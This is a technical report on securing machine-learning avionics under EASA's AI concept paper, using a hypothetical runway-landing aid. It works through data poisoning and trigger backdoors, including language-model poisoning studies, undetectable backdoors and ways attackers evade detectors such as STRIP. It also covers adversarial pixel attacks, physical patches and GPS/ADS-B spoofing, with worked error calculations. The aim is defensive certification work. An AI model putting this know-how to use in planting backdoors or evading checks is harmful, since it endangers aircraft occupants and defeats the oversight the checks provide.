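EASA adjusts its objectives according to the AI level and the assurance level of the item that contains the model. It treats the two levels as largely separate, so a Level 1A system, which only informs the pilot, may still be safety-critical. Depending on the assurance level, the applicant should satisfy an objective with independence (someone other than the person who did the work checks it), should simply satisfy it, or may decide whether to satisfy it.

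IS-01, IS-02 and IS-03 appear to apply at every assurance level, which fits their place alongside the safety assessment in what EASA calls the trustworthiness analysis. A developer whose landing aid could cause only minor harm would have fewer serious risks to treat, but would still need the risk assessment to show this.

A second scale applies where security measures can have a SAL, as they do in product certification. At its lowest grade, the applicant and the authority negotiate whether and how the applicant will satisfy the objective. IS-01 appears to apply at all three SALs, while IS-02 and IS-03 appear to be negotiable at SAL 1. This makes sense because engineers must know which risk a measure addresses before they can assign it a SAL. An applicant should still confirm the grades with the authority before planning its work around them.

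The first issue of EASA's concept paper, in 2021, had no separate scale for security, but the 2023 draft of the second issue included one. For the landing aid, the signature check at SAL 2 would need both a documented mitigation approach and evidence that it works. If the developer also scrambles the file format to slow down a casual intruder and assigns this measure SAL 1, it could propose a short analysis instead of a full test campaign, though the authority may refuse.

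The assurance level also determines whether EASA will consider the application. EASA excludes airborne items at levels A and B at first because experience is limited and because accepted methods do not yet exist for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It intends to revisit the limit as experience grows.

EASA excludes ground systems at software assurance levels (SWAL) 1 and 2, and at levels AL 1 to AL 3 on the DO-278A scale. Its table of objectives puts SWAL 2 and AL 3 in the same column as airborne level C, which EASA accepts. By that alignment, the limit is one level stricter for ground systems than for airborne systems.

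EASA also does not allow assurance level reduction for items within an AI/ML constituent. In conventional design, engineers may develop two independent items to a lower level than a single item would need, because the function fails only if both items fail. The landing aid's developer apparently cannot put two networks inside the constituent and claim level C for each when the function requires level B. To use a lower level, the developer would have to change the system outside the constituent so that a wrong output from the network no longer leads directly to a Hazardous condition.

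This rule may become less strict. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. According to a blog summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft would allow a one-level reduction for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or go below a set minimum. A blog is weak support for a design decision, so an applicant should rely on the final text.

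EASA also does not let applicants use extra safeguards to make up for gaps in information security. It lets them add what it calls safety risk mitigation, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup, when they cannot fully meet the objectives on learning assurance or explainability. The landing aid's developer can include a monitor among its measures under IS-02, but having one does not excuse it from the threat analysis.

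### A specimen answer to G2.d

A weak answer to G2.d for the landing aid might read: "Yes. The system uses encryption, access control and adversarial training, and the developer follows AMC 20-42." This could all be true, but it doesn't connect any measure to a threat or give the reviewer anything to inspect. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the weights file, but the attack in the earlier example replaces the file. Adversarial training, which means training the network on deliberately difficult images, may help against some altered inputs and fail against others.

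A stronger answer begins with a scope statement: "Yes, with one open item. This answer covers version 3.2 of the landing aid and the threat scenarios in the security risk assessment. The mitigation plan names an owner for each measure below." It then follows the component through its life. All results here are invented.

| Stage | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Conventional software outside the network withdraws the guidance if it conflicts with GPS and terrain data | Fault-injection report: the software withdrew the guidance in 198 of 200 dangerous cases, and analysis of the two misses led to a lower threshold |
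| Data | Two people approve every label change, and a log stores a digital fingerprint of each file | Exercise in which a colleague secretly altered 50 labels: comparison with the log found all 50 |
| Training | The training computers have no internet connection, and the team records the code, data and settings | A second team repeated the training from the records and obtained performance within the agreed tolerance |
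| Installation | The unit checks the signature and version of each software package | The unit rejected 60 altered packages and five genuine but outdated ones |
| Operation | The pilot compares the marked corners with the runway picture, and the unit records disagreements for analysis | Simulator trial with a projected pattern: 11 of 12 pilots broke off the approach in time |
| Update | The developer analyses each change and repeats the affected attack tests | Approved procedure and the complete record of one trial update |
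| Retirement | Maintenance staff erase the weights, and the developer restricts access to archived data | Laboratory examination of three returned units recovered no weights |

The answer ends with the open item: "One pilot in the simulator trial followed the false guidance. The projected-pattern attack has a protection score of 15, which is unacceptable for a Hazardous condition. The developer proposes to remove the guidance below 300 feet, so that the pilot completes every landing by eye. If the safety assessment confirms that the worst outcome is then Major, the remaining risk will be acceptable. Until then, the developer does not claim that this measure is sufficient."

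A reviewer can challenge this answer by asking for the log, repeating the signature test or questioning whether 12 pilots are enough. The label exercise also shows less than it seems to, because the log detects only changes made after the first approval. The developer would need another measure to catch a contractor who entered false labels at the start. By admitting the failure in the simulator, the developer shows that the trial could produce a bad result and gives the authority a specific limitation to assess.

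Some measures in the specimen depend on other people. The airline's technicians erase the weights, and the pilot compares the marks with the runway. These are assumptions about the security environment and belong in the risk assessment as well as in the answer to G2.d.

### Is IS-02 enough to answer G2.d?

EASA links G2.d only to IS-02, and the two do not match well. G2.d concerns whether measures are in place over the whole life cycle, but under the wording of IS-02, the applicant documents a mitigation approach. A developer could satisfy that wording with an excellent plan written before approval and still have almost nothing in place for updates or retirement.

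EASA's other remarks are stronger than the objective. In explaining the link, EASA asks the applicant to "implement procedures and processes" that avoid or mitigate a loss of safety. Under its suggested means of compliance, the applicant both describes and applies controls. But an applicant can meet the objective in other ways, and the objective itself does not require anyone to show that the controls operate.

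The link is also narrower in subject, because G2.d covers "overall security" while IS-02 concerns risks specific to machine learning. A stolen software-signing key would threaten the landing aid in the same way as any other avionics, so that risk may fall under AMC 20-42 rather than IS-02. The question also mentions robustness, but EASA does not list LM-13 or IMP-10, the objectives for testing the robustness of the trained and converted models. An applicant reaches them only indirectly, through EASA's example under IS-03.

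EASA would probably reply that nobody should read the link in isolation. IS-03 supplies the proof that controls work. ORG-02 has the organisation continuously assess the security risks of design, production and operation, and Part-IS makes managing such risks a legal duty. An applicant has to address all of these, even if the annex entry is short. In a paper on its approach to AI for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described the themes of its framework as most useful when considered together "rather than as separate checklists". One question it suggested for authorities was how a company detects and manages cyber threats after deployment.

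This reply deals with most of the objection. A competent authority that reviews the whole application will ask for test results and continuing processes whatever the annex lists beside G2.d. But an engineer who fills in the checklist row by row may attach the IS-02 document and move on, and a manager may take the completed row as proof that the product is protected for life. EASA already lists ORG-02 beside the sub-question of G2.c on kinds of attack, where the applicant only has to consider threats. It could easily list it beside G2.d too, where the applicant has to protect the system against those threats.

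Even on the generous reading, the objectives leave a gap at retirement. IS-03 deals with checking controls during development, and ORG-02 names design, production and operation. CM-01 includes archiving and retention periods, but its purpose is to preserve records, and a thief could use the preserved weights and training images. Part-IS may cover this material through an organisation's general duty to manage its risks, but only while the organisation is subject to the rules. If the landing aid's developer closes or sells its archive, no objective linked to G2.d identifies who must protect or destroy the copies.

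The choice of links could influence later rules because EASA is basing its rulemaking task on the second issue of the concept paper, according to the task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. Until EASA revises the mapping, an applicant can avoid the problem by answering G2.d with references to IS-01, IS-02, IS-03, ORG-02 and CM-01, and adding its own entry for retirement.

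## How can data and models be corrupted before service, and what prevents it?

An attacker can corrupt the landing aid before its first flight by changing its training images, its training software or the file that holds the trained network. Poisoning the data or the training process is often meant to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A white square painted beside a runway could be a trigger if the network has learned to misplace any runway that has one.

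The table lists the main routes of corruption and the objectives in the concept paper most directly relevant to each. The prefix DM stands for data management, LM for learning management, IMP for implementation on the aircraft's computer, CM for configuration management, and RU for reuse of models.

| Route | What an attacker could do to the landing aid | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Altered labels | A labelling contractor moves the marked runway corners in some images | DM-02-SL, DM-07 |
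| Inserted samples | Someone adds doctored pictures to a public collection that the developer downloads | DM-01, DM-07 |
| Trigger pattern | The attacker puts the same marking in selected images and gives all of them wrong labels | DM-07, DM-08 |
| Tampered pre-trained model | The developer builds on a published network that already contains a backdoor | RU-01 to RU-03 |
| Compromised training tools | A modified software library alters images in memory during training | LM-03, LM-07-SL, CM-01 |
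| Altered model file | Someone changes the weights after training, or the conversion program does | CM-01, IMP-04 to IMP-07 |

Most of these objectives are designed to catch mistakes. For deliberate corruption of data sets, EASA refers applicants, in a note on data quality, to its provisions for organisations, including ORG-02.

### The attacker's problem

Let *D* be the training set and *A*(*D*) the model that training produces from it. The attacker changes or adds at most *k* examples, which turns *D* into *D*′, and tries to:

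maximise the average error of *A*(*D*′) on images that contain the trigger,

while keeping *E*test(*A*(*D*′)) ≤ *E*max.

Here *E*test is the error on the developer's test set and *E*max is the largest error the developer will accept. This condition keeps the attack hidden, because a model that fails its tests never reaches an aircraft. The problem is hard to solve exactly, since the attacker would have to train a new model to evaluate each possible *D*′. But it can work well enough to simply put the same mark on *k* images and give them all the same kind of wrong label.

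On the landing aid, a small error in the labels is enough to matter. Suppose the camera covers 40 degrees from top to bottom in 512 pixels, so that one pixel is about 0.078 degrees. An aircraft on a 3-degree path, 1,000 metres from the runway threshold, is about 52.4 metres up. If the network marks the threshold five pixels too low in the picture, the angle below the horizon becomes 3.39 degrees, and the distance calculated from that angle and the height is:

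52.4 / tan 3.39° ≈ 885 metres

The landing aid would place the runway about 115 metres too near, and the marks on the pilot's display would be only five pixels off.

Suppose the attacker can alter 50 labels out of 100,000. If training minimises the squared error, the best output for images that the network cannot tell apart is the average of their labels. Among 1,000 such images, moving 50 labels by five pixels shifts the average by only 50 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.25 pixels, or about 6 metres at that distance, because the other 950 labels are correct.

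But if those 50 images are the only ones with a white square beside the runway, the network can distinguish them from the others. It achieves the lowest loss by learning the correct corners for ordinary runways and corners five pixels too low for runways with a square. The same 50 labels can then cause the full 115-metre error, but only where the attacker has painted the square. The test images contain no squares, so *E*test stays the same. This calculation is idealised, and a real network might need more than 50 examples to learn the pattern.

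### How many altered examples are enough?

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, used this method on a network that reads handwritten digits. They stamped a small square in the corner of 600 of the 50,000 training images and relabelled those images as the digit 7. The trained network read 98.86% of ordinary digits correctly, about as many as a network trained on clean data would, but it read 99.86% of stamped digits as 7, whatever the digit was.

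These triggers also work in the physical world. An attacker who has trained the network to respond to a marking can make it large and bold enough for the network to detect despite changes in distance, viewpoint and lighting. Gao and colleagues note that people may see a trigger, such as graffiti or a pair of glasses, without becoming suspicious.

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest experiment on how many poisoned documents an attack needs, using language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then random word fragments, to teach the model to produce gibberish after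 the phrase.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, because the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

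The figure of 250 does not apply to the landing aid, which learns from images and outputs positions. Neither experiment used runway images, so neither shows how many altered labels the landing aid could tolerate. The developer could measure this by altering 10, 50 and 250 labels in separate, isolated copies of its own data and training a network on each copy.

If a poisoning attack depends on the number of altered labels rather than their percentage, checking a fixed-size sample becomes less effective as the data set grows. Suppose an attack needs 250 altered labels and reviewers always check a sample of 1,000 images. With 100,000 images in the data set, the chance that the sample contains at least one altered label is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92. With a million images, it drops to 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22. Collecting more data can therefore make poisoning harder to find, even if it improves the network's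 average performance.

### Protecting the images and labels

Protection starts with knowing where each image came from. Under DM-01, the applicant identifies its data sources. For DM-07, EASA expects a clear trail from the final data sets back to the source data, with every operation reproducible. If the data come from outside, the applicant may start the trail later, provided it explains how the source was managed until then. For the landing aid, the trail might start when the contractor delivers the labelled images, in which case the developer depends on the contractor's controls for all earlier steps.

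The contract can reduce this dependence. EASA has the applicant set the data quality requirements that an outside labelling firm must meet. The developer could add security terms requiring the firm to record who labelled each image and with what tool, restrict who can change a label, and allow audits. These terms deter outsiders and help an investigation, but they do not stop a labeller with legitimate access from corrupting labels.

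The developer can find some false labels by checking them against independent data. If the camera aircraft logged its position and attitude, the developer can use that log and the runway's surveyed position to calculate where the runway's corners should appear in each image. A computer can then compare the labels with the calculated positions in all 100,000 images, whereas checking only a sample could miss false labels.

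The calculation is imperfect, however. If unaltered labels scatter around the calculated position with a standard deviation of two pixels, about 600 in 100,000 will be at least five pixels too low by chance, which can make the 50 altered ones hard to pick out.

Grouping the labels by who made them gives a better test. If the attacker labelled 2,000 images and moved 50 of the labels five pixels in the same direction, the attacker's average would be off by 0.125 pixels. Chance alone would typically shift it by 2/√2,000 ≈ 0.045 pixels, so an error nearly three times that size deserves a closer look. A careful attacker could hide the error by moving other labels slightly the other way. The check also fails if the attacker can forge the aircraft's position log.

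Coverage checks offer less protection. EASA suggests judging whether a data set is complete by dividing the operational design domain into boxes, for example by altitude and distance, and counting the images in each. Fifty extra images hardly change the counts, and the counts don't show whether any image contains a white square. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background in an image.

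The attacker may also target data preparation, which DM-03 to DM-05 cover. Cropping an image changes the coordinates of its corners, so one altered line in the cropping program could shift thousands of labels. EASA wants a mechanism that ensures the data still meet their quality requirements after every transformation. The developer could repeat the corner calculation after cropping.

DM-06 separates the test set from the training data. If a different group prepares the test set, an attacker who shifts labels generally must corrupt both groups' data to keep the tests from exposing the error. This separation offers little protection against a trigger, because the test group does not know which marking to include.

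EASA expects mechanisms that prevent corruption while data are stored, processed or transmitted. Once the data are approved, the developer can detect such corruption by recording a hash of every file, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file that changes completely if a single pixel or label changes. The developer should also sign the list of hashes with a key kept on another computer, because an intruder who can edit both the images and an unsigned list can make them match again.

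For large sets, the developer can build a Merkle tree by combining the hashes in pairs and repeating this with the results until one hash represents the whole collection. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of auditing as a defence for the navigation databases of electric air taxis. It would suit runway images equally well. DM-08, the final check on the data sets, is a good time to confirm that the hashes of the files used in training match the approved list. Like the log in the specimen answer to G2.d, the hashes reveal only changes made after approval.

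### Training tools and repeatable training

A compromised training library can add the white square and move the label in memory, without changing any file on disk. The hashes then still match, even though the network has learned from poisoned data. Under LM-03, the applicant documents the credit it seeks from the training environment and qualifies the environment accordingly. A developer that relies on its training computers to work as recorded must therefore justify that reliance.

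Suitable controls include a fixed list of approved software versions, a hash check before installation, and a log of every training run. EASA expects the applicant to manage data sets and the tools that transform them as configuration items under CM-01, which means recording their versions and controlling every change. A software bill of materials, which lists every component in a program, helps the developer check whether a newly discovered problem affects its tools. Version and hash checks will not catch unnoticed malicious code in the official release of a library, because that release will have the right version number and hash.

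Repeating the training on separate computers can expose such a library, as long as they do not use it too. LM-07-SL calls for evidence that the training process is reproducible, but EASA treats this mainly as a statistical matter. It wants a type of model simple enough not to vary much when the training data vary. Two networks can be reproducible in this sense and still have completely different weights.

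Security requires a stricter comparison. The second team in the specimen answer obtained similar performance, but that would not reveal a backdoor, because a network with a backdoor performs normally on ordinary images. If both teams use the same data, code, settings and random numbers, they can try to obtain identical weights, and any difference needs an explanation.

Identical weights are difficult to achieve because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect when a network moves from one computer to another, and it can also arise between two training runs. If the weights differ slightly, the developer has to work out whether rounding or tampering caused the difference. Even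 if the weights match exactly, the training data could still be poisoned, since both teams' models would learn the same backdoor from the same poisoned labels.

The random numbers used in training need protection too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes an attacker who must use the prescribed training algorithm and data, and controls only the randomness. For certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, this attacker can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with access to the weights and training data. The proof does not cover every neural network. As a precaution, someone outside the training team could choose the random number generator's starting value after the team has fixed the code and data. Repeating the training with the attacker's value would only reproduce the backdoor.

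### Models from elsewhere

Developers of vision systems often start with a network that someone else trained on general photographs. The early layers already detect edges and colours, so the developer keeps them fixed and retrains only the last layers for the new task. This method, called transfer learning, saves time and data. However, a backdoor in the fixed layers may survive retraining, because the new training images do not contain the trigger and so do not correct the network's response to it.

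Under RU-01, the applicant assesses the effect of reusing a model before building it into the system. The objective lists the intended behaviour, the operational design domain, performance, documentation, licensing and development level. It does not list possible tampering, so the applicant has to add this under IS-01.

RU-02 requires an analysis of whether the model's functions suit the new system, and RU-03 requires the applicant to identify unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. A backdoor is an unwanted function, but it does not appear in the vendor's documentation and has no setting to turn it off. The applicant could satisfy RU-03 for every function it knows about and still install the backdoor.

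A developer who uses an off-the-shelf model has less to inspect. EASA expects the applicant to prepare a test set, but not training or validation sets, since the vendor has already trained the model. For objectives LM-03 to LM-08, which include the training environment and reproducibility, the applicant can rely on the vendor's documents if they are good enough. This is reasonable for ordinary quality assurance, but it makes the vendor's own claims the main evidence that the model has not been poisoned.

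The buyer should therefore ask for evidence along with the model file, such as the vendor's signature on the file, the hashes of the training data, a record of the training software, and the name of any earlier model the vendor started from. The signature alone does not show that the vendor's own data were clean.

Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a language model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training. They did not test whether backdoors survive the full safety training that commercial language models receive. Training the landing aid's whole network from scratch on the developer's own images would cost more but would eliminate this route of attack.

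### From the trained model to the installed model

Converting the network for the aircraft's computer makes tampering harder to detect. Conversion changes the weights file's hash, so the trained model's hash can no longer show whether the installed model is genuine.

Under IMP-04, the applicant identifies every conversion and optimisation step, the tools involved, and the effect on the model's behaviour. IMP-05 covers the development of the converted model as software or hardware. Under IMP-06, the applicant verifies that the steps have not harmed the model's intended properties. Under IMP-07, the applicant assesses how differences between the training computer and the aircraft's computer could affect the model.

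Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, offer a way to set the tolerance. Let *f* give the true corner positions, *f̂*₁ the trained model's output and *f̂*₂ the installed model's output. For any image *x*:

|*f̂*₂(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ |*f̂*₁(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| + |*f̂*₂(*x*) − *f̂*₁(*x*)|

If conversion never moves an output by more than *ε*, the average error can grow by at most *ε*. Suppose the developer allows an average error of up to 2 pixels and the trained model's average error is 1.7. If conversion moves no corner by more than 0.3 pixels, the installed model will also meet the limit on the same images, and the developer need not repeat the original accuracy test.

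Comparing the original and converted models only on the images in the data set is a sound check for rounding errors but a weak one for sabotage, because a backdoor added during conversion would leave those outputs unchanged. Even the strictest standard that Valot and colleagues define, which requires identical outputs for every image in the set, would not rule out such a backdoor.

Comparing the installed model with its approved description can also reveal tampering. Valot and colleagues describe a network as a graph of mathematical operations, in a form that does not depend on the training software. If someone added an operation that detects a white square, the installed model would contain a step missing from the approved description. Changing the weights does not alter the graph, so the developer also needs to compare their values. Two teams could convert the trained model on separate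 computers, using independently obtained copies of the software, and check that the resulting files are identical. The developer can then sign the package, since signing it any earlier would protect the wrong file.

### Can a test find a backdoor?

EASA gives STRIP as an example of how to verify robustness against poisoning before a model enters service. Gao and colleagues designed it for classifiers, which assign each image to one of several classes. STRIP relies on the fact that a strong trigger overrides everything else in the image.

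The method makes *N* copies of an incoming image and blends each with a different clean image. If the original is an ordinary handwritten 8, blending it with a 5, a 3 or a 0 confuses the network, and its answers vary. If the 8 has the attacker's square in the corner, the network keeps answering 7. STRIP measures this with entropy, which is low when the network is certain and high when it is not:

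*H* = (1/*N*) Σₙ (−Σᵢ *p*ₙᵢ log₂ *p*ₙᵢ)

Here *p*ₙᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class *i* for blended copy *n*. *H* is about 0.08 if the network gives 99% to one class and 1% to another for every copy, and 1 if it always splits evenly between two classes. The defender sets a threshold and treats any image with a lower *H* as suspicious.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on handwritten digits, small photographs of objects and animals, and German traffic signs. When they set the threshold to wrongly reject 1% of clean images, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of images with a trigger overall. They were also able to eliminate both kinds of error on the photographs and traffic signs.

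These rates apply when an image with the trigger reaches the detector. STRIP was built to run while the model is in use, when the attacker has to show the trigger. Before service, the developer has images with the trigger only if the poisoned examples are still in the training set, which STRIP could then screen. At the published rates, screening 100,000 images, 50 of them poisoned, would produce about 1,000 false alarms and nearly 50 correct ones, few enough for people to inspect by hand. If the model was bought without its training data, there may be nothing to screen.

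The landing aid has a more basic problem, because its network outputs positions, not the class probabilities needed to calculate entropy. The developer could instead measure how much the predicted corners move when it blends images, but this would not catch the attack in the earlier example. That backdoor shifts the corners five pixels from the runway's actual position, so the output still depends on the image and varies under blending much as a clean output would. A backdoor that always gave the same corners would be easier to detect this way, but the pilot would also notice it more easily on the display.

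Attackers can also adapt to the test. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to retrain a network so that images with and without the trigger have similar entropy, which prevents a threshold from separating them. Ghazanfari and colleagues still list STRIP as a defence for the cameras of air taxis, along with Neural Cleanse, which searches a finished model for patterns that could be triggers. An applicant could use their survey to find candidate methods, but would still need results from its own kind of network.

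Theory suggests that better tests will not solve the whole problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows how a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model using a digital signature scheme. Only inputs that contain a valid signature trigger the backdoor, and nobody can forge a signature without the attacker's key. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a tester who can only submit images and observe the outputs has no practical chance of finding such an input.

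*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, preprint, October 2026) argues that an attacker who works only through labels cannot install a trigger condition that is too hard for a defender to learn. The network had to learn the trigger from examples, so a defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same kind of data, can run the same training and learn the condition too.

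The proof covers reconstructing a trigger but not detecting that one exists. The defender must already have examples marked as containing the trigger or not, and a developer who suspects nothing won't have them. The proof also does not apply when the attacker writes to the weights directly or controls the random numbers. It is still a good reason for the landing aid's developer to keep the original images and the label log. If the aid ever misplaces a runway that has a white square beside it, investigators could search the archive for similar images and work out what else might trigger the error. If the attacker used the training software, the archive may contain no such images, so the developer has to rely more on its control of the training computers.

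## How can a model in use be deceived, probed or overloaded?

Even if a developer keeps the training data clean and protects the weights all the way to the aircraft, someone can still attack a landing aid through its inputs, without changing the model. A chosen input can make the model give a wrong output (evasion). An attacker can also use a series of inputs to learn how the model works (an oracle attack), and some inputs take so long to process that the answer arrives too late.

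### Searching for the worst small change

Let *x* be an image, *f*(*x*) the true positions of the runway corners and *f̂*(*x*) the network's output. The attacker looks for a change *r* that solves this problem:

maximise *L*(*f̂*(*x* + *r*), *f*(*x*)), subject to ‖*r*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

Here *L* measures the error and ‖*r*‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so *ε* limits how visible the change can be. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed might instead limit the change to a small part of the image but alter that part completely.

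A tiny example shows why this works. Suppose a classifier decides whether a four-pixel image contains a runway. Each pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the classifier reports a runway if this score is positive:

*s*(*x*) = *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 2*x*₃ − *x*₄ − 0.3

The image (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4) has a score of 0.6 − 0.6 + 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the classifier correctly detects a runway. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.06, and lowers the score most by darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. This gives (0.54, 0.36, 0.44, 0.46). The score drops to −0.06, and the classifier no longer detects the runway.

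The drop equals *ε* times the sum of the weights' sizes, or 0.06 × 6 = 0.36. Random noise of the same size is much less dangerous. If every pixel moved up or down by 0.06 at random, only one of the 16 possible combinations would lower the score enough to change the answer.

This difference grows with the size of the image. If *n* pixel values all have weights of size *c*, the attacker can move the score by *εcn*, while random noise typically moves it by about *εc*√*n*. One of the landing aid's images has 786,432 pixel values, so the attacker can move the score about 887 times as far as noise typically does. A network can therefore work for years despite ordinary camera noise and still fail when someone changes each pixel by no more than that noise would.

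A real network is not linear, but an attacker who has its weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how the error responds to a slight change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the worst direction:

*r* = *ε* × sign(∇ₓ*L*)

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, bringing the total change back within the limit after each one, and usually finds a change that causes a worse error. For the landing aid, the attacker only needs to shift the runway's position in the output, since an error of five pixels in the earlier example placed the threshold about 115 metres too near.

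### Pixels, objects and false signals

A digital attack changes the image after the camera has recorded it. To do this in flight, an attacker would need control of the landing aid's processing unit or the link from its camera, and with that access it would be simpler to forge the guidance itself. Developers can still easily run thousands of digital tests to see how sensitive the network is, but these tests don't show that someone on the ground could produce the same error.

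A physical attack changes the scene in front of the camera, often with a printed pattern called an adversarial patch. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) points out that this attacker needs no access to the digital image, only the ability to put an object in view. However, distance and viewing angle change the patch's size in the image, which weakens it, and many earlier studies tested their patches only digitally. To allow for this, an attacker can optimise one patch *p* over many viewing conditions *t*:

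maximise the average over *t* of *L*(*f̂*(*A*(*x*, *p*, *t*)), *f*(*x*))

where *A*(*x*, *p*, *t*) is the image with the patch added as it would appear from that distance and angle, in that light.

This is hard to do near a runway because objects cover few pixels from a distance. If the 40-degree camera in the earlier example has the same field of view horizontally, one pixel spans about 1.4 metres at 1,000 metres, so a board 5 metres wide covers fewer than four pixels. At 200 metres it covers about 18. A sheet lying flat on the ground is worse for the attacker, because it looks about 19 times shorter from the shallow angle of an aircraft on a 3-degree path. A 5-metre square sheet would be only about one pixel tall at 200 metres. An upright board or a very long painted pattern would work better.

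The projected-image attack in EASA's glossary may be one of the harder ones to carry out on the landing aid. In *FlyTrap*, a study of attacks on camera drones, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) note that earlier projector attacks depended on the lighting and needed a flat surface nearby, which makes them unreliable outdoors in daylight. A projector would be a more serious threat to a system approved for night landings.

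Attackers can also forge the signals that a sensor receives. Ghazanfari and colleagues distinguish jamming, which drowns out satellite navigation signals, from spoofing, which replaces them with counterfeits so the receiver calculates a false position. They describe a similar weakness in ADS-B, which aircraft use to regularly broadcast their identity, position and velocity. The messages have no encryption or authentication, so someone with an inexpensive software-defined radio can make nonexistent "ghost" aircraft appear. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also covers aircraft that change the identity in their own messages to pass as another aircraft.

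A model can work correctly and still be deceived by a forged signal, an attack known as spoofing. Its output is right for the position it received, but the aircraft is somewhere else. Making the model less sensitive to small changes in its input therefore does not protect against spoofing. Systems without machine learning are vulnerable too, since an attacker can also forge the radio signals of a conventional instrument landing system.

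The table compares these routes for an aircraft on approach. The ratings in the last column are judgements, not measurements.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Plausibility near an airport |
|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels | Control of the processing unit or the camera link | Low: this access allows simpler attacks |
| Printed board or painted pattern | A site in the camera's view, or entry to the airfield to mark the runway | Moderate outside the fence, lower on a runway that staff inspect |
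| Projected image | A powerful projector close to the surface | Low by day, higher at night |
| Spoofed satellite navigation | A transmitter within radio range | High: the attacker can stay off the airfield |
| False ADS-B reports | A software-defined radio within range | High where the receiver has no independent check |
| Sound aimed at a stabilised camera | A loudspeaker close to the aircraft | Low for an aeroplane, higher for a small drone |

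The landing aid's network works from the camera, but a spoofer could still attack the aid through GPS. A false GPS position could fail a cross-check with the camera and cause the aid to withdraw correct guidance. Small drones have more sensors that an attacker could target. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, list gyroscopes, accelerometers, magnetometers, GPS modules and barometers among the sensors that feed a drone's flight controller.

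### Experiments on aviation systems

Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, tested a network on LARD, a public collection of real and simulated runway images from landing approaches. They altered 2,221 synthetic images and 103 real ones with seven algorithms, including the two gradient methods above. They report the average error across six quantities, such as distance along the track and the aircraft's pitch. The network had already trained on altered images, so the results are for a defended model.

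Research on taxiing has often used TaxiNet, a neural network that uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *SAVER* (2024) describes a simulated test with random noise in place of an attack. The aircraft started 5 metres to one side of the centreline, with a heading error of 10 degrees, and taxied 100 metres at 5 metres per second.

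Xie and colleagues attacked drones that follow a person. Such a drone keeps its distance by keeping the box around the person the same size in the picture. If the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone moves forward. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the tracking network draw the box too small. Since the size of an object in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, a box that is too small by a factor *s* brings the drone from distance *d* to:

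*d*′ = *s* × *d*

If the pattern halves the box, a drone that was following at 10 metres moves in to 5 metres. The pattern must keep working as the drone approaches, so the researchers optimised it for a sequence of shrinking distances. They assumed that the attacker had bought the same model of drone and worked out how its tracking network operates.

*Banshee* (2026) describes an attack on the stabilised mount, or gimbal, of a drone's camera. Sound injected into the mount disturbs the camera so that the tracking software switches to a different target. Bench and flight trials included attacks with and without direct contact with the drone. Background noise made the sound attack harder.

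Such research has a longer history in collision avoidance. ACAS Xu, an unmanned-aircraft version of a system developed for the FAA, gives turning advice based on readings such as the distance to the other aircraft. An experimental form replaces its large lookup table with 45 neural networks. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports small input changes that altered the advice of one of these networks. Experts on the system confirmed that the errors were real but considered them minor borderline cases. *ReLUSyn* (2021) describes a more deliberate attack, in which the attacker alters the sensor readings to produce wrong advice chosen in advance, such as "strong left" when the correct action is "strong right".

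The table below gives results from the experiments with a measured effect. Ghazanfari and colleagues summarise two of these from other research. One used patches to hide an aircraft from an object detector, and the other sent false transponder signals to ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu.

| System | Attack and conditions | Result | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
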